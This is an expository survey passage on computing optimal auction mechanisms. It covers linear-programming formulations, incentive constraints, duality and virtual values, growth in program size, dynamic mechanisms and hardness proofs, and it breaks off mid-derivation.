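# Computing optimal mechanisms as agents and types multiply: linear programs, their limits, and continuous types

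## The design problem and the linear program that solves it

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies rules for making decisions among people who hold private information. Auctions, votes and contracts are all *mechanisms*, which turn participants' reports into an outcome and often payments. A designer chooses the rules to serve a goal, such as the participants' total welfare or a seller's profit, whereas much of economics takes the rules as fixed and studies how people behave under them.

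The standard hard case is a seller who has several items and several bidders and wants to earn as much as possible. Roger Myerson solved the one-item case in 1981 with a short formula. Nobody has a general formula for two or more items, so researchers have turned to computers. When each participant's private information can take only finitely many forms, the best mechanism is the solution of a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that software routinely solves at moderate sizes. But the program grows very fast as agents and items are added, and it has infinitely many unknowns when a value can be any number in an interval.

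### Types and truthful reports

The participants are *agents*, such as the bidders in an auction. An agent's *type* is her private information, for instance what each item is worth to her. The *type space* is the set of types an agent may have, and a *type profile* is one type for every agent. The designer does not see the types but knows how likely each one is. An agent's utility is the value of what she gets minus what she pays, and she cares only about her average utility.

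Agents will lie if they gain by it. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives a small example. A seller owns an object that is worth either $0 or $80 to him, and a buyer values it at either $100 or $20. Each trader knows only his or her own value and thinks the other's two values equally likely. Suppose a mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, recommends a trade at the midpoint. This seemingly fair rule gives a seller with value $0 a reason to lie. If he tells the truth, he sells at $10 or $50, for an average profit of $30. If he claims $80, he sells only to the buyer with value $100, at a price of $90, for an average profit of $45.

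Myerson fixes this by making some trades random. We call a seller eager if he values the item at 0, and a buyer eager if he values it at 100. Two eager traders always trade, at a price of 50. If only one is eager, they trade with probability 5/6, at a price equal to the other trader's value. An eager seller then expects a profit of 33.33 whether or not he lies, so he has no reason to lie. However, one time in twelve, a mutually beneficial trade fails to happen.

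The repaired plan is *Bayesian incentive compatible* (BIC): truth-telling is best for each agent on average, if the others are truthful and she knows the distribution of their types. It is not *dominant-strategy incentive compatible* (DSIC), a stricter standard under which truth-telling is best whatever the others report. For example, an eager seller who learned that the buyer had reported 100 would earn 50 by being truthful and about 67 by claiming 80. DSIC is more robust because it does not depend on agents' beliefs about each other. But every DSIC mechanism is also BIC, so a designer who requires DSIC can do no better than one who requires only BIC, and may do worse.

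The other basic requirement is *individual rationality* (IR), which means that no agent does worse by taking part than by staying out. It too has a strict version, which holds for every type profile, and a looser one, which holds on average over the other agents' types.

A designer can confine the search to *direct* mechanisms, which ask each agent for her type, and among those to the ones in which the truth is her best answer. The *revelation principle* is the theorem that the designer loses nothing by this restriction, even though few real auctions ask people outright for their values and in many of them a sensible bidder shades her bid. To prove it, take any mechanism and strategies that form an equilibrium in it, meaning that no agent gains by changing her own strategy alone. Then build a second mechanism that asks for types, works out the move each agent's strategy prescribes for her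 reported type, plays those moves in the original and carries out the result. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002), describe the added step as an interface layer between the agents and the original mechanism.

Suppose a bidder with value 100 does best to bid 60 in a sealed-bid auction. In the new mechanism she reports 100 and the interface enters 60 for her. If a different report could help her, a different bid would have helped her in the original auction, and her strategy there would not have been an equilibrium. The outcomes and payments are the same as in the original auction. Several economists found this argument independently in the late 1970s and early 1980s, building on ideas of Allan Gibbard and Robert Aumann.

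The revelation principle is useful because it replaces a search over an unbounded space of games with a search over direct mechanisms. A direct mechanism consists of two functions on type profiles, one for who gets what and one for who pays what. Truthfulness and participation become inequalities on those functions.

### The program in symbols

Take $n$ bidders and $m$ items. An *additive* bidder values a bundle at the sum of her values for the items in it, so her type is a list of $m$ numbers, $v_i = (v_{i1}, \dots, v_{im})$. The *support size* $K$ is the number of values that one item can have for one bidder. Write $v$ for a type profile, $v_{-i}$ for the types of everyone except bidder $i$, and $f(v)$ for the probability of the profile. For every profile $v$ there are two kinds of unknown: $x_{ij}(v)$, the probability that bidder $i$ receives item $j$, and $p_i(v)$, the amount she pays.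 With the notation of Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026), in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, the seller's problem is to maximise expected revenue,

$$\sum_{v} f(v) \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(v),$$

subject to three families of constraints.

**DSIC**, for every bidder $i$, every true type $v_i$, every false report $v_i'$ and every $v_{-i}$:

$$\sum_{j} v_{ij}\, x_{ij}(v_i, v_{-i}) - p_i(v_i, v_{-i}) \;\ge\; \sum_{j} v_{ij}\, x_{ij}(v_i', v_{-i}) - p_i(v_i', v_{-i})$$

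**IR**, for every bidder $i$ and every profile $v$:

$$\sum_{j} v_{ij}\, x_{ij}(v) - p_i(v) \;\ge\; 0$$

**Supply**, for every item $j$ and every profile $v$:

$$\sum_{i} x_{ij}(v) \le 1, \qquad x_{ij}(v) \ge 0$$

The left side of the DSIC inequality is the bidder's utility from reporting truthfully, and the right side is her utility from misreporting, still valued at her true $v_{ij}$. Jiang and colleagues express IR as an inequality of the same form by adding a fictitious type that receives nothing and pays nothing, so that staying out is equivalent to reporting that type. For BIC, the designer averages both sides of the DSIC inequality over $v_{-i}$, which leaves far fewer inequalities. A designer who wants to maximize welfare keeps the constraints and changes the objective.

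The values $v_{ij}$ and the probabilities $f(v)$ are known numbers, and the unknowns $x$ and $p$ never multiply each other, so every line above is linear. For the problem to be a linear program, $x_{ij}(v)$ must also be free to take any value between 0 and 1. An outcome that gives an item with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 is a *lottery*. If the seller rules lotteries out, each $x_{ij}(v)$ must be exactly 0 or 1, and the problem becomes a search over discrete allocations, which is hard in general. With lotteries allowed, any weighted average of two permissible mechanisms is also permissible, and linear programming applies. Conitzer and Sandholm made this argument for arbitrary outcomes, with one unknown probability for each outcome at each type profile.

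Besides being computationally convenient, lotteries can earn strictly more. The chapter *Automated Mechanism Design*, which presents Conitzer and Sandholm's work at length, gives an example with a single buyer and two items, A and B. The buyer wants only A with probability 0.3 and only B with probability 0.3, and in each case values the item she wants at 1. With probability 0.4 she is flexible and values either item at 0.75, with nothing extra for having both. The best mechanism without lotteries earns 0.825. If the flexible buyer can get A for 0.75, then so can the buyer who wants only A, and the seller loses 0.25 on her.

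In the optimal mechanism with lotteries, the seller offers the flexible buyer A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, at a price of 0.75. The buyer who wants only A values this lottery at 0.75, so she gains nothing by switching to it, and the buyer who wants only B values it even less. The seller collects every buyer's full value, 0.9 on average.

That mechanism amounts to a *menu* of outcomes and prices from which the buyer in effect chooses: A for 1, B for 1, the gamble for 0.75, or nothing at no charge. Any truthful mechanism for one agent has this form. With several agents and DSIC, each agent faces a menu that depends on the others' reports but not on her own. A 2025 survey by Curry, Fan and colleagues, also titled *Automated Mechanism Design*, connects this view to the geometry of truthful mechanisms.

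### One buyer, one item, two values

The smallest interesting case has one buyer and one item that is worth 1 or 3 to her, each with probability 1/2. Here $K = 2$. With a single agent there is nobody else to have beliefs about, so DSIC and BIC coincide. The unknowns are $x_1$ and $x_3$, the chances that a buyer who reports 1 or 3 gets the item, and the payments $p_1$ and $p_3$. The seller maximises $\tfrac12 p_1 + \tfrac12 p_3$ under these constraints:

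- a buyer with value 1 takes part: $x_1 - p_1 \ge 0$
- a buyer with value 3 takes part: $3x_3 - p_3 \ge 0$
- a buyer with value 1 does not claim 3: $x_1 - p_1 \ge x_3 - p_3$
- a buyer with value 3 does not claim 1: $3x_3 - p_3 \ge 3x_1 - p_1$
- supply: $0 \le x_1 \le 1$ and $0 \le x_3 \le 1$

At a price of 1, both types buy and the seller earns 1. At a price of 3, only the buyer with value 3 buys, half the time, and the seller earns 1.5. Both prices satisfy every constraint. For a mechanism in between, suppose a buyer who reports 1 gets the item with probability $q$ and pays $q$. A buyer with value 3 could report 1 and get a surplus of $2q$, so the seller can charge her at most $3 - 2q$. Revenue is then $\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(3 - 2q) = 1.5 - \tfrac12 q$, and the best $q$ is 0.

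That argument covers one family of mechanisms. To show that no other mechanism does better, we use duality. A linear program maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. If we multiply each inequality by a non-negative weight and add up the results, and the total bounds the objective by some number, then no solution can exceed that number. The *dual* program finds the weights that give the lowest such bound. Whenever the original program has an optimum, the lowest bound equals the optimal value, so every optimal mechanism has a short proof of its optimality, called a *dual certificate*.

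In the example, put weight 1/2 on the constraint that a buyer with value 3 does not claim 1, weight 1 on the constraint that a buyer with value 1 takes part, and weight 0 on the other truthfulness and participation constraints. Adding up gives

$$\tfrac12\,(3x_3 - p_3 - 3x_1 + p_1) + (x_1 - p_1) \ge 0,$$

which rearranges to

$$\tfrac12 p_1 + \tfrac12 p_3 \;\le\; \tfrac12\,(-1)\,x_1 + \tfrac12\,(3)\,x_3.$$

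The left side is the revenue of an arbitrary truthful mechanism. Since $x_1$ is at least 0 and $x_3$ is at most 1, the right side is at most 1.5. The price of 3 earns 1.5, so it is optimal.

The numbers $-1$ and $3$ are the *virtual values* of the two types. Cai, Devanur and Weinberg (2018), in *A Duality-Based Unified Approach to Bayesian Mechanism Design*, define the virtual value of a type $t$ in a finite one-item problem as

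$$\varphi(t) = t - \frac{(t' - t)\cdot \Pr[\text{value} > t]}{f(t)},$$

where $t'$ is the next value up. For $t = 1$ this is $1 - (3-1)\cdot\tfrac12 / \tfrac12 = -1$. Nothing lies above 3, so $\varphi(3) = 3$. The subtracted term is the revenue that the seller gives up on higher types when she serves this one. Cutting the price from 3 to 1 gains a sale worth 1 half the time and loses 2 on the other half, a net change of $-\tfrac12$, which is exactly $f(1)\,\varphi(1)$.

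The program doesn't directly limit the sign or size of the payments, so the weights give an upper bound only if the payments cancel out of the Lagrangian (the objective plus the weighted constraints). Cai and colleagues read this condition as a flow through a network. Each type receives an inflow equal to its probability and passes everything it receives on to the types it might imitate, or to the option of staying out. Here the type with value 3 receives 1/2 and sends it to the type with value 1, which adds its own 1/2 and sends 1 to the option of staying out, and these flows are the weights 1/2 and 1. Cai and colleagues proved that any such flow, for any finite number of types and items, yields virtual values and an upper bound on revenue, and that the flow with the lowest bound gives the optimal revenue exactly.

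### Myerson's auction

With one item and any number of bidders, the same recipe works in full. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, treated bidders whose values are independent and continuous, with distribution function $F_i$ and density $f_i$ for bidder $i$. Her virtual value is

$$\varphi_i(t) = t - \frac{1 - F_i(t)}{f_i(t)},$$

the limit of the finite formula as the gaps between values shrink. If it rises with $t$, and the item is worth nothing to the seller, the optimal auction gives the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, so long as that is not negative. The winner pays the lowest value she could have reported and still won. If the virtual value dips somewhere, Myerson replaces it with an average over a suitable interval, a step known as ironing, and the rest goes through.

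With values uniform between 0 and 100, $\varphi(t) = 2t - 100$. The seller should run a second-price auction with a minimum price of 50, in which the highest bidder wins if they bid at least 50 and pays the second-highest bid or 50, whichever is larger. With a single bidder, this means offering the item at a fixed price of 50, for an expected revenue of 25. When bidders' values come from different distributions, the bidder with the highest value need not win. For example, a bidder with value 60, drawn uniformly between 0 and 100, has virtual value 20 and loses to a bidder with value 50, drawn uniformly between 0 and 70, who has virtual value 30.

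The finite program gives the same answer. *Automated Mechanism Design* used a standard solver to design an auction for two bidders with values uniform over 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The resulting auction keeps the item if both bidders report less than 0.5 and otherwise sells to the higher bidder. The virtual values for those five points are $-1$, $-0.5$, $0$, $0.5$ and $1$.

The auction is DSIC, yet it is optimal among all BIC mechanisms. It needs no lotteries except to break ties. Each bidder's virtual value depends only on her own distribution, so each additional bidder adds only one more function to compute.

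Independence matters, though, as Myerson's own counterexample shows. Two bidders each value the item at 10 or 100, and their values tend to agree. Myerson noted that the problem is a linear program when there are finitely many values. The optimal expected revenue here is 70, which is the full expected value of the item to whichever bidder values it more. To achieve this, the seller requires anyone who reports 10 to accept a side bet that pays her 15 if her rival also reports 10 and charges her 30 if the rival reports 100. The bet is fair for a bidder whose value is 10, but a bidder with value 100 who reports 10 loses money on it on average. The auction also has a second equilibrium in which both bidders always report 10, because the revelation principle guarantees only that truth-telling is one equilibrium. If the seller may never pay money to bidders, the optimum falls to 66⅔.

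No comparable formula exists for several items, because a bidder can then understate any combination of her values, and which of those lies constrain the seller depends on the distribution. The exact solutions for several additive bidders cover only narrow cases. For example, *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (Liu, Liu and Wang, 2026) solves the case of independent, identically distributed values with two possible levels, and *Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items* (Okada and Mikami, 2026) solves the case of values uniform on $[c, c+1]$ with $c$ large enough.

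## How the linear program grows with agents, items and values

The example with one buyer, one item and two values had four unknowns, few enough to solve by hand. With two bidders and three items, the same kind of program can have millions of constraints.

### Counting unknowns and constraints

An additive bidder has $K$ possible values for each of $m$ items, and so $K^m$ types. With $n$ bidders, that gives $(K^m)^n = K^{nm}$ type profiles. At every profile the designer has to choose $nm$ allocation probabilities and $n$ payments. The number of unknowns is therefore

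$$n(m+1)\,K^{nm}.$$

There is one DSIC constraint for each bidder, each profile and each of the $K^m - 1$ false types that the bidder could report there:

$$n\,K^{nm}\,(K^m - 1).$$

IR adds only $n$ constraints per profile and supply adds $m$, so the DSIC constraints dominate.

With two bidders, three items and five values per item, each bidder has $5^3 = 125$ types, and there are $125^2 = 15{,}625$ profiles. Each profile has 8 unknowns and $2 \times 124 = 248$ DSIC constraints, for a total of 125,000 unknowns and 3,875,000 constraints. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, calculated the size of this program to compare it with neural networks, and a commercial solver took 69 hours to solve it.

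Solving the dual program instead does not avoid the problem, because the number of weights grows with the number of DSIC constraints, as Jiang and colleagues point out.

BIC constraints average over the other bidders' types, so there is one for each combination of bidder, true type and false type, or $nK^m(K^m-1)$ in all. In the example that is 31,000 instead of 3,875,000.

But each BIC row is much longer. A DSIC row involves a bidder's $m$ allocation probabilities and one payment at two profiles, the true one and the false one, which makes $2(m+1) = 8$ unknowns. A BIC row involves the same quantities for every combination of the other bidders' types, which makes $2(m+1)K^{(n-1)m} = 1{,}000$ unknowns. Multiplying the number of rows by their length gives 31 million coefficients for both versions. The totals are equal for any $n$, $m$ and $K$, because averaging merges $K^{(n-1)m}$ short rows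 into one long row.

The number of unknowns also stays the same, since the designer must still specify an outcome for every profile. The real saving under BIC comes from replacing these unknowns with each type's average allocation and payment (the reduced form), because a BIC constraint depends only on those averages. Liu and colleagues note that this replacement fails under DSIC, whose constraints do not average over the others' reports, and that no general compact program is known for that case.

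### What one more bidder, item or value costs

The formulas give these sizes for a few small auctions:

| Bidders | Items | Values per item | Types per bidder | Profiles | Unknowns | DSIC constraints | BIC constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 125 | 15,625 | 125,000 | 3.9 million | 31,000 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 216 | 46,656 | 373,248 | 20 million | 92,880 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 million | 8 million | 2.0 billion | 2.0 million |
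| 3 | 3 | 5 | 125 | 2.0 million | 23 million | 727 million | 46,500 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 625 | 390,625 | 3.9 million | 488 million | 780,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 625 | 244 million | 3.7 billion | 457 billion | 1.2 million |

Adding a third bidder to the setting in the top row enlarges the program more than adding a fourth item or a sixth value. A third bidder multiplies both the unknowns and the DSIC constraints by almost 190. A fourth item multiplies the constraints by about 126 but the unknowns by only 31, and a sixth value multiplies the constraints by about 5.

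With $n$ bidders, $m$ items and $K$ possible values per item, there are $K^{nm}$ type profiles. Another bidder multiplies this number by $K^m$, because each of her types can occur alongside every existing profile. Another item multiplies it by $K^n$, because each bidder has one more value to report. So adding an item increases the number of profiles more than adding a bidder does when there are more bidders than items, and less when there are fewer. With ten bidders, three items and five values, an eleventh bidder multiplies the number of profiles by 125, while a fourth item multiplies it by almost 10 million.

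For a fixed number of bidders and items, the program grows only polynomially in the number of values $K$, because $K$ is the base of the power and not part of the exponent. The degree of the polynomial can still be high. The number of DSIC constraints is roughly $nK^{(n+1)m}$, which grows as the ninth power of $K$ for two bidders and three items, and as the sixteenth for three bidders and four items. With two bidders and three items, doubling the number of values from 5 to 10 multiplies the constraints by about 516, a larger increase than adding the third bidder causes.

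This matters most when $K$ comes from a grid over continuous values, because the designer then wants $K$ to be large. Dividing each grid interval into $r$ parts multiplies the number of profiles by $r^{nm}$. Curry and colleagues observe in their survey that although the program grows "only" polynomially as the grid gets finer, sufficiently accurate grids produce very difficult programs even for a few items.

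All of these counts assume additive bidders. A bidder may instead have a separate value for every bundle, for instance because two items are worth more together than apart. There are $2^m - 1$ non-empty bundles, so with $K$ possible values for each she has $K^{2^m - 1}$ types, which is doubly exponential in the number of items. With five values per bundle, she has 78,125 types for three items, compared with 125 for an additive bidder, and about 30 billion for four items. Two such bidders and three items already give 6 billion profiles. But a unit-demand bidder, who values a bundle at the value of the best item in it, still has only $K^m$ types, because $m$ numbers describe her type.

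### Polynomial in what?

Despite this growth, the founding result on computing mechanisms is positive. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that, for any fixed number of agents, a designer who may use lotteries can find the best mechanism in time polynomial in the number of types. The result holds under both DSIC and BIC and for any objective that is easy to compute.

With two agents and $T$ types per agent, there are $T^2$ type profiles. For each profile, the linear program has one variable per outcome, the probability of choosing that outcome. DSIC adds about $2T^3$ constraints and BIC about $2T^2$. A linear program can be solved in time polynomial in its size, so an optimal mechanism can be computed in time polynomial in $T$ and the number of outcomes. This depends on allowing lotteries, because the problem without them is NP-complete even for two agents.

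The same argument works with more agents, but the exponent grows. For $n$ agents the program has $T^n$ profiles and about $nT^{n+1}$ DSIC constraints. If each agent has 100 types, two agents give 10,000 profiles and ten agents give $10^{20}$. Conitzer and Sandholm note that merely describing a mechanism takes space exponential in the number of agents, so the approach is practical only for a few agents.

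The number of outcomes can also grow exponentially. An auction outcome specifies who gets each item, if anyone, so with $n$ bidders and $m$ items there are $(n+1)^m$ outcomes. Five bidders and ten items have about 60 million. If bidders are additive, the allocation affects their utility only through the probability of getting each item, so the program needs $nm = 50$ allocation probabilities at each profile instead of 60 million.

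An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. So the verdict depends on how we write the input down, and for an auction there are three natural ways:

- *A profile list* gives the probability of every type profile and has $K^{nm}$ entries. The designer needs it if different bidders' values may be correlated in arbitrary ways.
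- *A type list* gives the probability of every type of every bidder and has $nK^m$ entries. It is enough if the bidders are independent of each other, even if one bidder's values for different items are correlated.
- *Item distributions* give the probability of every value of every item for every bidder, which takes $nmK$ entries. They are enough if all the values are independent. If all the values also follow the same distribution, then $K$ entries and the numbers $n$ and $m$ will do.

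With two bidders, ten items and five possible values per item, listing every type profile takes 95 trillion entries, listing each bidder's types takes 19.5 million in total, and listing the item distributions takes 100.

The size of the linear program is always polynomial in the length of the profile list, because the number of DSIC constraints is less than $n$ times the square of the number of profiles. It is polynomial in the length of the type list only if the number of bidders is fixed, and in the description length of the item distributions only if the numbers of bidders and items are both fixed.

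Suppose a single buyer has two possible values for each item. With 10 items she has 1,024 types, and the program has about a million constraints. With 20 items she has about a million types, and the program has about a trillion constraints. The item distributions only double in length, from 20 probabilities to 40, while the number of constraints grows a millionfold. The profile list grows a thousandfold, and the number of constraints is still roughly the square of its length. The same algorithm therefore takes polynomial time in the length of the profile list but exponential time in the length of the item distributions.

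Recent theory mostly uses the shortest description. Liu and colleagues give the algorithm one distribution $F$ and the numbers $n$ and $m$ in unary, so each additional bidder or item makes the input one symbol longer. A table of the optimal mechanism has $K^{nm}$ rows, too many to print in time polynomial in the length of this input. They therefore ask only for a representation from which an algorithm can quickly compute the allocation and payments at any given profile.

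The linear program can be very large even when the underlying problem is easy. With one item and 20 bidders, each with two possible values, the program has about a million profiles and 42 million unknowns, but Myerson's auction solves the same problem with 40 virtual values. The sizes in the table therefore describe only one method, and a better method might need much less computation. For several items, hardness proofs rule out a comparable shortcut in general, under standard assumptions about computation.

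### Mechanisms that run over time

So far the mechanism has run once. If the designer deals with the same agents repeatedly, the number of periods becomes another exponent.

The seller could avoid this by running a separate mechanism in each period, but she may lose a great deal of revenue. Papadimitriou, Pierrakos and colleagues (2014), in *On the Complexity of Dynamic Mechanism Design*, consider a seller with one item to sell today and another to sell later to the same buyer, who does not yet know the later item's value. Suppose today's item is worth 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and so on up to 1,024 with probability 1/1,024, and otherwise nothing. The later item's value is independent and follows the same pattern up to $2^{1024}$, so its average is 1,024. Any fixed price on either day earns less than 2 on average, so separate sales earn less than 4 in total.

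The seller does better by linking the two sales. She charges the buyer's reported value $r$ for today's item and gives the buyer the later item free with probability $r/1024$. Reporting $r$ costs the buyer $r$ today and brings a benefit of $r$ on average later, so the buyer gains nothing by misreporting. The seller earns the average value of today's item, which is 10.

To find the best linked mechanism, the designer has to rule out lies that span several periods. Papadimitriou and colleagues note that lying on either day alone may leave the buyer worse off, yet lying on both days may benefit her. The number of such combined lies is exponential even for two days. For auctions in which both days' prices depend only on the first day's report, they found a small program. The seller needs to consider only prices equal to one of the buyer's possible values, plus a price of zero and a refusal to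 sell. With ten possible values on each day, the program has one unknown for each combination of 12 prices, two days and ten reports, or 240 in total.

They also proved, more generally, that the best auction with lotteries for a constant number of independent bidders can be computed in time polynomial in the number of types and the number of days. But if a type is a whole sequence of values, the number of types can grow exponentially with the number of days, since $K$ values per day over $D$ days allow up to $K^D$ types. That is probably why Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design*, describe the same result as holding for a constant number of periods.

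Zhang and Conitzer study a broader problem with a single agent, in which the designer's actions can change the agent's future situation. In one of their examples, a company manages a research group for five years. Each year the group reports whether its progress was satisfactory and whether it wants no new member, an intern or a full-time employee, which makes six possible reports. Suppose the company also has six possible responses. Its best policy may depend on everything that has happened so far, and each year multiplies the number of histories by 36. The program then needs $36^5$, or about 60 million, probabilities for the fifth year alone, and would need $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ for the tenth year of a ten-year plan.

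The group can lie in far more ways. In the second year there are 36 possible histories and six true situations, so a plan for lying has to choose a report in each of 216 cases. That allows $6^{216}$ plans, a number with 169 digits. Zhang and Conitzer showed that the designer can ignore almost all of them. She only has to rule out each single lie at a single moment, as long as she does so after every history, including those that could arise only from an earlier lie. An agent who plans several lies can then replace the last one with the truth and do no worse, and can repeat this until no lies remain.

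This reduces the number of incentive constraints to roughly the number of histories times the square of the number of situations. The program's size is then polynomial for any fixed number of periods, but still exponential in the number of periods. A better encoding would not help in general, because Zhang and Conitzer also proved that for long horizons it is NP-hard to guarantee even slightly more than 7/8 of the best possible result.

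Finding the best mechanism is also NP-hard when the mechanism must be memoryless, meaning that its action depends only on the current year and situation. Memoryless mechanisms can do arbitrarily worse than the best mechanism overall. If the agent always told the truth, a memoryless mechanism would be optimal, because the company would face an ordinary planning problem.

The exponential growth disappears when the agent is myopic and cares only about her immediate payoff. Zhang and Conitzer proved that the best mechanism then needs to depend only on the previous period's situation and action and the current situation and date. Their algorithm for this case takes time proportional to the number of periods. The myopic assumption fits an agent that is a series of short-lived ones, such as a research group with high staff turnover.

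All of these programs assume that the designer can commit to what she will do later. If a seller of two items cannot commit, on the second day she will charge whatever price is most profitable given what she has learned about the buyer. Papadimitriou and colleagues showed that her best mechanism may then need several rounds of communication on the first day. The revelation principle fails in that setting, so the designer cannot limit her search to direct mechanisms.

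## Proofs that exact optimisation is intractable

To rule out a shortcut for selling several items, like Myerson's formula for one, researchers need an argument that covers every possible algorithm. They get one by showing that a fast algorithm for finding optimal mechanisms would also quickly solve problems that computer scientists have long believed to be hard.

### NP-hard and #P-hard problems

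The main puzzle is subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some numbers in a list of positive integers add up to a given target. For 2, 3, 5 and 6 with target 8, the answer is yes, since 2 + 6 = 8. A proposed solution is quick to check, but no known algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time for every list. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Subset-sum is *NP-complete*, meaning that it is NP-hard and belongs to NP.

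The task in the counting version is to find how many subsets reach the target. In the example there are two, because 3 + 5 is also 8. *#P* (read "sharp P") is the class of such counting problems, and a problem is *#P-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in #P. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because the count shows whether any solution exists. Most researchers think it is much harder, since a single subset proves that a solution exists, but nobody knows a general way to give a short proof of the exact number of solutions for a long list.

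Researchers use a *reduction* to prove that mechanism design is hard. This is a polynomial-time method for turning any subset-sum problem into an auction problem whose optimal solution reveals the answer to the subset-sum problem. A fast algorithm for optimal auctions would therefore also solve subset-sum quickly. The hardness result is conditional, because nobody has proved that subset-sum has no fast algorithm. It also applies only to the worst case, because the reduction produces only auctions of a special form, and others may be easy to optimise.

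### Mechanisms without lotteries

Conitzer and Sandholm proved their NP-completeness result for choosing a mechanism, without lotteries or payments, to maximise the total welfare of two agents. For DSIC, the reduction starts from a network of $n$ points, some pairs of which are joined by a line. An *independent set* is a set of points no two of which are joined, and finding the largest one is NP-hard.

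Each agent has $n$ possible types, one per point. If both agents report the same point, the mechanism picks either a good outcome, worth 2 to everybody, or a poor one, worth 1 to agents of that type and disastrous for any other type. If they report two points joined by a line, the mechanism has to give one agent a very large payoff and the other 1. If the first agent's point has the good outcome, the agent who gets 1 would lie and report that point to get 2. A truthful mechanism therefore cannot have the good outcome at both ends of a line. The points with good outcomes form an independent set, and the best mechanism makes this set as large as possible.

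The encoding fails if the mechanism can randomise. Suppose the mechanism favours each agent with probability 1/2 whenever a line joins their points. Both agents then expect a large payoff, neither gains by lying, and every point can have the good outcome. The optimal mechanism therefore no longer contains any information about independent sets.

For BIC, Conitzer and Sandholm start from the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of objects within a weight limit. They give the other agent one type per object, with probability proportional to the object's weight. A BIC constraint averages over these types, so it becomes a limit on the total weight of the chosen objects.

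Auctions leave less room for such constructions, because nobody can invent outcomes and payoffs at will. Chen, Matikas and colleagues (2017), in *On the Complexity of Simple and Optimal Deterministic Mechanisms*, studied a single additive buyer whose values for the items are independent, with two possible values per item. Finding the best menu without lotteries is #P-hard even here. One might blame the menu itself, since a menu can set a separate price for each of the $2^m$ bundles of $m$ items. But in their hard instances one of two very simple menus is always optimal:

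- the seller offers only the bundle of all items, at the sum of the low values;
- the seller offers each item at its high value, and the bundle of all items at a discount that she can easily compute.

Both menus are easy to write down, but it is hard to determine which one earns more. A seller therefore has no polynomial-time test for whether item prices alone are optimal, or whether she should sell only the full bundle, unless every #P problem can be solved in polynomial time. Chen and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for a constant number of items.

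Banning lotteries does not always make the problem harder, even though it turns a linear program into an integer one. For a unit-demand buyer with independent values, choosing the best item prices is in NP, while finding the best menu of lotteries is #P-hard. Hardness without lotteries therefore doesn't imply hardness with them, or vice versa, so each case needs its own proof.

### How a price can encode a count

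Many of the #P-hardness proofs construct instances in which two mechanisms earn almost the same revenue, and which one earns more depends on a count of subsets. *Optimal Pricing is Hard* (Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos, 2015) uses the simplest form of this technique, for the problem of finding the best price at which to sell all the items to an additive buyer as one bundle.

Take the numbers 2, 3 and 5 with target 5. Create an item for each number, worth that number to the buyer with probability 1/100 and otherwise worth nothing. Add a fourth item that is worth 6 with probability $p$ and otherwise 1. At a price of 1 the bundle always sells, for a revenue of 1. At a price of 6 it sells if the fourth item is worth 6, or if the fourth item is worth 1 and the other three total at least 5. If $Q$ is the probability that those three total at least 5, the price of 6 earns

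$$6\,\bigl(p + (1-p)\,Q\bigr).$$

The best price is always 1 or 6, and it switches from 1 to 6 as $p$ rises. At the switch, the two prices earn equal revenue. Anyone who can find optimal prices can locate the switch by trying different values of $p$, and can then solve for $Q$.

Here $Q = 0.010099$. Multiplying by $100^3$ gives $10{,}099 = 1 \cdot 99^2 + 3 \cdot 99 + 1$. The digits 1, 3 and 1 count the single numbers, pairs and triples that sum to at least 5. The same calculation with target 6 gives three subsets instead of five, so exactly two subsets sum to 5. The general proof uses much smaller probabilities so that the digits can be read separately however long the list is.

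This result applies only to finding the best bundle price. A seller who can use any mechanism might do better with a very different one, which might be easy to find.

### One buyer, independent items, lotteries allowed

Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Optimal Mechanism Design* that computing the optimal mechanism is #P-hard even when the seller may use lotteries and there is only one additive buyer, whose values for the items are independent and each take one of two rational values. This is about the simplest setting with more than one item. The input consists only of each item's low value, the gap to its high value and the probability of the high value.

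The optimal menu can require a lottery even with two items. Suppose a buyer values the first item at 1 or 2 and the second at 1 or 3, with all four combinations equally likely. The optimal menu offers both items for 4, and a lottery for 2.5 that gives the first item for certain and the second with probability 1/2. This menu earns 2.625 on average, while the best menu without lotteries earns 2.5.

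The theorem covers descriptions of an optimal mechanism in any format. Daskalakis and colleagues require only that the seller can compute the description in polynomial time, and that buyer and seller can then play the mechanism together in polynomial time. Another of their examples shows why the buyer's computation must count towards the time limit. A buyer is known to value three items at 3, 5 and 6. With a small probability she also has a budget of 10, in which case no bundle is worth more than 10 to her. The best mechanism sells all three items for 14 if she has no budget. If she has one, it sells her the bundle with the largest total value that does not exceed 10, which is the items worth 3 and 6, for 9. If the seller offered the items worth 5 and 6 for 10 instead, a buyer without a budget could take that offer and gain 1, so the seller would have to cut the price of 14.

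When there are many items, finding that bundle is a subset-sum problem, even though the buyer has only two types. The seller could avoid solving it by pricing every bundle at the sum of its items' values and letting the buyer search for the best one. That menu is easy to write down, but the buyer then has to solve an NP-hard problem to choose from it.

The proof of the main theorem starts from the full linear program, in which a type is the set $S$ of items that the buyer values highly. Daskalakis and colleagues keep only the constraints against lying about a single item. In this relaxed program an optimal mechanism always gives the buyer the items she values highly, and everything else follows from $u(S)$, the utility left to type $S$. If $d_i$ is the gap between the two values of item $i$, and $p(S)$ the probability of type $S$, the program becomes

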